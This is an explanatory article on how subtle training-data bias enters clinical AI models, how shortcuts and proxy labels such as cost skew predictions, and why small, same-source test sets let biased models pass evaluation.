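# Subtle training-data bias in clinical AI: detecting it, predicting it and removing it

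## What is training-data bias in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that learns from data to help with diagnosis, triage, risk prediction or treatment. Some models read X-rays or photographs of the retina. Others use a medical record to estimate the chance that a patient will develop kidney failure or return to hospital. Language models, which take in and produce text, now do some of the same work. All of these models learn from data from past care, which was uneven. Some people saw a doctor more often than others, some instruments worked better on some bodies, and some patients had diseases that went undiagnosed.

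Training-data bias is a systematic distortion in the data a model learns from, whether in the choice of patients, the measurements or the answers attached to each case. Random noise, such as typing errors, largely cancels out across a million records, but a systematic error skews the data in the same direction for the same kind of patient, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

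### Training and testing

Suppose developers want a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They gather old X-rays and give each a label, "pneumonia present" or "pneumonia absent". They set some aside and train the model on the rest. In training, the model turns an X-ray into a score between 0 and 1, and a program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the score would be closer to the label next time. After many thousands of images, the scores track the labels. The model can use any feature that correlates with the labels to do this, including shortcuts, which are features with no medical connection to the label, such as a hospital's mark on the film.

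The cases set aside form the held-out test set. Developers need one because a model can fit the peculiarities of its training cases and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which only half of 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models had checked for overfitting with suitable methods.

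A language model is trained in the same loop on different material. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict each next word from the words before. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the label. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions paired with answers that physicians approve of. Bias can enter at both stages, and in pretraining it comes from text that no person has read through. A language model may return a paragraph of advice, so testers must first decide what would count as a mistake, whereas a pneumonia model returns one number that they can check against the label.

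A hospital turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold and flagging every patient who scores above it. The table shows the result for 1,000 invented patients, 800 men and 200 women.

| Patients | Diseased | Diseased and flagged | Healthy | Healthy and cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 90 | 700 | 630 | 90% | 90% |
| Women | 20 | 12 | 180 | 162 | 60% | 90% |
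| All | 120 | 102 | 880 | 792 | 85% | 90% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags: TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives (diseased and flagged) and FN is the number of false negatives (diseased and missed). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model does not flag. A subgroup is a set of patients who share an attribute, such as sex. A disparity is a difference in performance or decisions between subgroups, whatever its cause. Here, the model's sensitivity is 90% for men and 60% for women. This disparity is barely visible in the bottom row because only 20 of the 120 diseased patients are women.

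Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, here 120 × 880 = 105,600 pairs, in which the diseased patient has the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5, and a model that ranked every diseased patient above every healthy one would reach 1. Developers often quote the AUROC as their main result, and it too is calculated over all patients together.

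### Four routes into the data

*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 sources of bias in medical imaging alone, from data collection to deployment. Most bias in training data comes from which patients the data include, what the instruments measured, how the cases were labelled, and which quantity the developers chose to predict.

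A well-known example of a skewed sample comes from predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A model trained on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 93.6% of them male, predicted 55.8% of inpatient episodes up to 48 hours before clinicians recognised them, with an AUROC of 0.921. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, models trained on these records did worse in female populations. A skewed sample does not always have this effect. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, researchers trained two kinds of model on intensive-care data from one sex and applied them to the other. The models transferred without problems in both directions once the researchers had corrected for the different rates of kidney injury, but they performed worse in patients aged 16 to 30.

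Measurements can be wrong even when every group is well represented in the data. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin, so skin pigment affects the reading. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters read 1.71 percentage points higher than arterial blood measurements on average, 2.60 higher in Black patients and 2.47 higher in Asian patients. The racial gap widened at lower readings, where an error matters more. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study of 26,603 intensive-care patients, in which the oximeter missed low oxygen in 3.6% of white and 6.2% of Black patients. A model that takes oximeter readings as input will have the same error in its data, and Nazer and colleagues point out that adding more Black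 patients to the dataset would not remove it.

The error also leaves a pattern in the data that a model can detect. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity from a few vital signs with an AUROC of 0.72 when the oxygen values came from an oximeter and 0.60 when they came from an arterial line. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) still describes the error in devices on the market.

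Labels go wrong when the people who assign them know more about some patients than about others. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) trained diabetes risk models on a US health survey that included a blood test, so participants with undiagnosed diabetes still counted as having it. If they had used only doctors' diagnoses as labels, the models would have predicted diagnosis rather than the disease itself, and could have underestimated risk in groups with less access to care.

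The last route is the choice of a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the developers care about. Researchers often group faulty labels and poorly chosen proxies under "label bias", which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. The distinction still matters in practice because developers choose the proxy themselves and can choose a different one, whereas they are given the faulty labels.

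### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented proxy is the cost of care, used as a stand-in for the need for care. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined one of the largest, which Government Technology identified as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

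The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race) and returned a risk score for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and spending. They then asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for the outcome of interest, the absence of bias between white (W) and Black (B) patients means

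E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

that is, the same average outcome at every score. With health as the outcome, the equation failed badly. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Their blood pressure was higher too, and their diabetes and anaemia more severe. To gauge the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a swap, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

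They found the cause by using cost as Y in the same equation, which then very nearly held: in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The algorithm was predicting spending, as its makers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Barriers that come with poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors may all contribute to that gap, though the researchers did not estimate how much each contributes. Whatever the reasons for the gap, an accurate forecast of cost must understate the needs of Black patients.

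If the label caused the bias, changing it should reduce the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
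| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

By the usual measures of accuracy the three are close, and a developer could have defended any of them. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first to the last. (The 46.5% of the simulated swap is not a target that the 26.7% missed, since the swap used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance.)

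The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health and cost, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is one measure of the scores in one company's data, and it does not show who later received better care.

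Optum, the UnitedHealth company that developed the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The study's figures weaken this defence, because they show that doctors did little to correct the scores, although they had room to. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference well within chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

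Removing inputs can also reduce the bias, even when the label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic data that the study had released to protect patients' privacy, and kept future cost as the label. They removed past costs and demographics from the inputs, which cut the number of predictors from 150 to 128. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size, and more Black patients. The removed inputs had helped to predict cost more than illness.

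Few outsiders could repeat this analysis on another product. Commercial algorithms are usually secret, and an auditor who sees only the scores can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the outputs, the quantity the algorithm was built to predict, and a record of the patients' later health that did not depend on spending. Without that health record, the algorithm would have passed their audit. The study's biggest limitation is that its main analysis compares only two groups. This is typical of research in the United States. Runquist (2026) notes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that the evidence there is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

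### Subtle bias, and unfairness

A subtle bias is a small distortion that makes no individual record look wrong and leaves average performance intact, though the harm it causes can still be large. The oximeter fits this definition most closely, because its average error in Black patients exceeded the average for everyone by less than one percentage point, and no single reading would have looked odd to a nurse. The spending gap in the care-management data was not small, but it was well hidden. Each claim recorded real spending, and Black patients cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker. Black patients cost less only when compared with equally sick white patients, so a check of the raw averages would have suggested the opposite gap.

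Bias in this sense is statistical. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* defines it as the expected value of the error, which one can measure without deciding whether anybody acted wrongly, and often nobody did. Drukker and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict admission to intensive care from a hospital's past admissions. If the hospital admitted some groups less readily, the labels reflect that pattern, even though the staff may only have followed the existing rules. Other writers include a moral judgement in the definition. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, for example, treats bias as performance disparities that lead to "unfair or harmful outcomes". This usage settles by definition a moral question that people disagree about.

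In lung cancer screening, equalising the rates at which groups qualify for a scan could harm some patients. Coots and colleagues applied a standard risk score to participants in a large US trial. At the recommended threshold of 2% risk, 74% of Black participants qualified, compared with 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. Some researchers would equalise these rates so that the groups share the benefits and burdens of screening. To bring every group to 62%, however, the threshold would have to fall to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and rise to about 2.6% for Black people, some of whom would then lose a scan likely to help them. Coots and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should be judged by its consequences for patients. Their argument is strong where the risk estimates are sound, but a biased label could make those estimates wrong.

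Removing a distortion can itself raise a moral question. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history of disease, which medical records capture less well for Black patients. An algorithm that did not use race underpredicted their risk. Adding race as an input improved the predictions and raised Black patients' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Many researchers still want race removed from clinical formulas because they fear that including it makes race look like a biological fact.

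## How does a small skew in the data change what a model does?

Training does not separate signs of disease from accidents of how the hospital took the picture, so a model tends to use those accidents as shortcuts whenever they help it match the labels. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) gives two examples. Some X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) show the drain that doctors had already put in to treat it, and some photographs of skin lesions show marks that dermatologists drew beside the lesions. A model that looks for the drain will score well on such X-rays but may miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If the dataset doesn't record who had a drain, the untreated patients are a hidden subgroup.

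### A worked example

Suppose that one scanner prints a small mark on its images, and that the mark appears on 80% of the malignant training images and 20% of the benign ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, meaning that the mark is four times as common on malignant images. If the mark is otherwise unrelated to what the image shows, Bayes' rule gives

odds of malignancy = odds from the rest of the image × likelihood ratio.

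If the medical evidence in an image gives even odds (1 to 1), the mark raises them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4, so it lowers the probability to 20%. Both figures are correct in the training hospital, but in a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis, both shifts are errors because the true risk is 50% with or without it.

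Now let the mark appear on 55% of malignant and 45% of benign images. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.22, and the borderline image moves only to 55% or 45%. The table compares the two skews for an invented model that would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the medical evidence alone. (It assumes that half of all images are malignant, that the medical evidence follows a bell curve in each group, and that the second hospital's scanners print the mark on a random half of images.)

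| | Mark on 80% and 20% | Mark on 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline image, with and without the mark | 80%, 20% | 55%, 45% |
| AUROC in the training hospital | 0.945 | 0.901 |
| AUROC where the mark means nothing | 0.843 | 0.899 |
| Decisions that the mark changes there, at a threshold of 50% | 20 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

The weak skew changes the AUROC by about 0.001 in either hospital, which few test sets are large enough to detect. It also barely affects clear cases. An image that would score 95% on the medical evidence alone still scores between 94% and 96%. But at a threshold of 50%, the mark determines the decision for every image that would otherwise score between 45% and 55%, and this changes the answer for about 3 patients in 100.

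### Models that recognised the hospital

Real datasets can contain skews as large as the first one. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of those without it came from Mount Sinai, so the likelihood ratio for a Mount Sinai image was about 4.5.

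A model trained on pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled figure was higher than both because knowing a patient's hospital helps only when the test mixes hospitals. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A second model, trained to identify an image's source, was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

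These figures alone don't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital, since Indiana's patients and labels also differed in other ways. So Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise on the pooled images doesn't depend on them.

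Cropping out the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to show left and right would not have solved the problem. The source-naming model did rely on the token, but when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the model could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia rates differed between the two (41.1% and 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through images by hand that the departments used machines from different manufacturers.

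The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme case of this skew. Few X-rays of infected patients were available in early 2020, so developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, and any difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. They report AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on images from the same source as the training data, and 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other source.

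The researchers then edited the images to find out what the models used. For one negative image, the model estimated the chance of COVID-19 at about one in a million. When they replaced the image's left-right marker with one from a positive image, the estimate rose to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. The models may also have learned some real signs of disease, since their importance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. Probably few patients were affected. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", although at least one such model had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

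Later studies of COVID-19 data suggest that the skew came from how developers assembled the datasets. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, models trained on combined sources had a precision (the share of flagged patients who are truly ill) of 0.94 to 1.00 on internal tests but 0.10 to 0.61 on other datasets. Models trained on a single source had a much lower precision on internal tests, 0.65 to 0.72, but roughly maintained it on other datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found such differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

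A neural network can tell two data sources apart even when they differ very little. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied an imaging method that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back. They had images of 295 people, 153 of them with narrowed leg arteries, from two machines of the same commercial model. After they corrected the images for known defects in each machine, a neural network still identified which machine had produced an image with an AUROC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image.

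The team then varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data. When both machines and both diagnoses are equally common, this correlation equals the difference between the two percentages in the worked example, so 80% and 20% give 0.6, and 55% and 45% give 0.1. Bias was evident at 0.25. At 0.5, the disease model's specificity differed between the machines by 50 percentage points and its sensitivity by 31 points. With no correlation, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

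Bender and colleagues attribute the size of the effect to the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. Recognising the machine was trivial, but detecting the disease was hard (an AUROC of about 0.77), so even a modest correlation made the machine the easier feature to use for predicting the label. Researchers distinguish a feature's utility, which is how much information it gives about the label, from its detectability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The two machines were different versions of the same device, however, so machines of the same version may be harder to tell apart.

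### Race in medical images

Hospitals and scanners leave marks on images that a person can often find once told to look, but radiologists had generally assumed that an X-ray does not show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on data from other hospitals.

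The researchers mostly failed to explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, against more than 0.95 for the images. Hiding the bones' brightness made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave predictions better than chance. The cue seems to be spread across the image, so cutting out one part would not remove it.

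*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) later tested the claim about radiologists by having three board-certified radiologists try to identify sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did well on sex but were only marginally better than guessing on race.

The finding does not hold equally for every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart at several institutions. Their race predictions were weaker, transferred poorly, and appeared to rest on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. The finding is also not limited to images, since models in *Bias in vital signs?* inferred ethnicity from vital signs.

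### Encoding is not the same as using

Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race. A model trained to find disease may also learn information about race, and this may affect its diagnoses. Most of a neural network, the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final prediction layer weighs and adds the features to produce a score. Researchers usually test a disease model for race information by freezing its backbone, replacing the final layer and training the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the features encode race.

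*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why being able to recover race from a model's features does not prove that the model uses race to detect disease. As an invented example, suppose D measures disease, R measures race, and the two are unrelated. The backbone produces two features, a = (D + R) / 2 and b = (D − R) / 2. Both contain race, and a new layer can recover it exactly as a − b. But the disease layer computes a + b, which equals D, so race cancels out and the model encodes it without using it. If D and R were correlated in the training data, the model could not separate them so cleanly.

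Glocker and colleagues also questioned whether the known disparities between racial groups came from the models. In one of their two datasets, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and 33% of their scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for white patients and 42% for Asian patients. When the researchers resampled the test set to even out such differences, the disparity shrank. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the researchers could not establish whether race and disease were related in the models' output.

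Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately how much models encode patient characteristics and how much they use them. The researchers studied six foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain once and reuse for many tasks. They took the features that each model produced for 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from one characteristic. They then retrained the disease classifier on what remained and recorded how much its AUROC fell.

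| Attribute | How well the features encode it (AUROC) | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing heart failure information reduced performance the most, even though the features encoded it least well of the three attributes. Across 24 attributes and 10 findings, how strongly an attribute was statistically linked to a finding explained about half of the variation in performance loss. This fits the likelihood-ratio example, in which an attribute matters to the extent that it predicts the label. The method removes only linear traces, and a more flexible model could still predict race from what was left with an AUROC of 0.91. However, a check with a nonlinear method on five attributes gave the same ranking.

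Making race harder to predict does not necessarily narrow racial gaps in diagnostic performance. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) trained models on X-rays with everything outside the lungs blanked out. On images from another hospital, this lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but the average gap in diagnostic AUROC between races stayed at about 0.08. The masked models were also worse at diagnosis. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to privacy leakage.

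Other evidence suggests that encoding demographic attributes does matter. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images encoded age, race and sex, and linked that encoding to performance gaps between subgroups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) linked differences in one foundation model's features across sexes and races to differences in how well it detected disease. Both findings are associations, and a third factor, such as different disease rates, could explain them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct test, which checks whether a model's fairness changes as its encoding of an attribute changes.

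The photoacoustic study gives the clearest evidence of when a model uses such a shortcut, because it controlled the correlation between the machine and the disease label. When the two were correlated, the disease models used the machine-specific signal. The early layers of the network still encoded the machine when there was no correlation, but this barely affected the diagnosis. Encoding the machine therefore makes a shortcut possible, and the model learns to use it when the machine is linked to the label in the training data.

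The small drop in AUROC that Kim and colleagues measured after removing race from chest X-rays is weaker reassurance than it looks, because AUROC is a poor measure of small shifts near a threshold. In the worked example, removing the 55% mark would lower the model's AUROC by about 0.0014 in the training hospital, almost exactly as much as removing race did, yet that mark changed 3 in 100 decisions elsewhere.

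*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found no significant racial difference in AUROC in any of 299 chest X-ray models at either of two hospitals. But with the same threshold for all patients, the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not help, with a median difference of 9.6 percentage points, against 8.9 with unbalanced data. The models may be using race, but the scores of healthy patients could also differ between groups for other reasons, such as age or other illnesses.

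## Why can a biased model pass its tests before release?

A test can miss a bias because it uses a poor measure, such as AUROC for the 299 chest X-ray models. More often, the problem is the test set, which tends to come from the same source as the training data and contain the same labelling errors, and which includes few patients from small groups.

### Test cases from the same source

Developers usually make a test set by drawing cases at random from their data before training, so the test set has the same regularities as the training set, including accidental ones. If a scanner's mark appears on 80% of the malignant images in the training set, it will appear on about 80% of those in the test set, and relying on the mark will improve a model's score on both. Developers can therefore use the test set to detect overfitting, but not a shortcut that also works on the test cases.

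Such a test can even favour the biased model. In the earlier example of the scanner mark, the model that used the mark would score higher than one that relied only on the medical evidence, so a developer choosing by test score would pick it. That model would then do worse in a hospital where the mark doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind, the dermatologists' ink marks mentioned earlier, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A doctor may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. The ink then carries information about the diagnosis, and a model must use it to get the best possible score on these photographs. But in practice, the model would often be used on lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

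Splitting data carelessly into training and test sets makes the test even easier. Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* that medical data come in clusters, so related cases, such as several scans of one patient, can end up in both sets. The model may then score well partly because it was trained on other scans of the same patients. The test set can also have a smaller share of patients with complications than the clinic does.

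### Labels with the same errors

Suppose 100 patients in a group of 1,000 have a disease, but doctors diagnosed only 70 of them. The other 30 are labeled healthy in both the training and the test data. The table compares two invented models that never flag a truly healthy patient.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients flagged (of 70) | 63 | 63 |
| Undiagnosed patients flagged (of 30) | 0 | 20 |
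| Sensitivity according to the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity according to the labels | 100% | 97.8% |
| True sensitivity | 63% | 83% |

Model A scores slightly better against the labels because the 20 undiagnosed patients Model B found count as false alarms. A larger test set with the same labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. To detect the error, the developer needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the original diagnosis, such as the blood test in the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues.

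Outsiders often cannot judge how good the labels are. Galanty and colleagues cite a review of competitions in which research teams test their models on a common dataset. The review covered the competitions that a leading medical-imaging society registered between 2021 and 2023. In 76% of them, the organisers did not adequately report the instructions they had given to the people who labelled the images.

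### Averages over unequal groups

An overall score leaves wide room for poor performance in a small group. In the invented example with 800 men and 200 women, the model missed 18 diseased patients. If all 18 had been among the 20 diseased women, the overall sensitivity would still be 85%, but the sensitivity for women would be 10%. In general, the lowest sensitivity a group can have is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

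where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the diseased patients. (If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.)

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% in the published studies, and women made up 47% of the patients on average, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients in the datasets that reported ethnicity. A model could miss every diseased patient in a group of that size and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%. These figures are mathematical limits, and Walston and colleagues don't suggest that the product performs this badly for anyone, but a buyer who has seen only the overall figure can't rule it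 out.

Reporting results by sex, age and race closes part of this gap. It does not help patients whose shared attribute nobody recorded.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a large, correctly labelled test set leaves much of a model's behaviour untested. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed, and can produce many different models that fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce models that perform equally well on held-out cases but may differ on others.

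Suppose that two features each match the label in 90% of images. One is a sign of disease, and the other is a colour cast that happens to accompany disease in the training hospital. A model that uses only the sign and a model that uses only the cast will both be right 90% of the time on held-out images from that hospital, so this test gives the developer no way to choose between them. On images from a new camera whose colours are unrelated to disease, the first model will still be right 90% of the time, but the second will do no better than chance.

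D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in two kinds of medical model. They first trained ten models, differing only in the random seed, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The models scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The team also trained ten models to recognise skin conditions. Their overall scores were close too, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied more. Ten models of each kind give only a rough idea of how large the effect is in general. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who retrains a product and gets the same overall score may have changed which patients it makes errors on.

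Medical language models trained on deliberately corrupted text also performed as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on uncorrupted text (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*).

Developers can also miss bias by testing models individually when the released system combines several. In some clinical systems, language models now discuss a case before reaching a decision. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang built 20 such teams from five models and four ways of arranging the discussion. They gave the teams emergency cases based on 120 real hospital visits, in versions that differed only in the words for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs the teams rated the version with a Black patient as more urgent, and in the other three they rated the versions equally urgent. The individual models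 could pass checks of accuracy and of group averages while the team still treated patients who differed only in race differently.

### Too few patients

Suppose a developer suspects that a model's sensitivity is 85% in most patients but 80% in one group. To have a good chance of confirming this, the developer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

diseased patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.85 and 0.80, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

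Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the disease. So if 5% of people have it, the developer must test about 18,000 people from the group to find 900 who do. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample must include about 360,000 people. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| Fall in sensitivity | Diseased patients in each group | People from the smaller group | People in the whole sample |
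|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 70 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 85% to 75% | 250 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 85% to 80% | 900 | 18,000 | 360,000 |
| 85% to 83% | 5,300 | 105,000 | 2,100,000 |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high. A random sample contains far more diseased patients from the larger group than the formula requires, and this surplus makes the comparison more precise. With the surplus included, detecting a five-point gap takes about 500 diseased patients from the smaller group, which still means sampling about 200,000 people. A developer can instead seek out patients with a known diagnosis, which costs much less, but these patients may be sicker or easier to diagnose than those the model will be used on.

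Actual test sets are much smaller. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined public summaries of devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If half of 300 patients had the disease and half of those were women, the test would include 75 diseased patients of each sex. That is enough to detect a gap of about 20 points. A real gap of five points would be statistically significant only about one time in eight. The other seven times, the developer could truthfully report that the test found no significant difference.

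Walston and colleagues had the more modest goal of estimating a product's sensitivity in each sex to within five percentage points. At a sensitivity of 90%, this requires 139 patients of each sex who have the disease. In one study of a tuberculosis detector, 10% of patients had the disease, so the study would have needed about 2,800 patients, but it had 1,232. Of 21 datasets that researchers had used to test such products, 14 were probably too small.

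Testing more groups raises the risk of false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and the model is equally good in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter threshold for significance lowers this risk but requires even more patients to detect a real difference.

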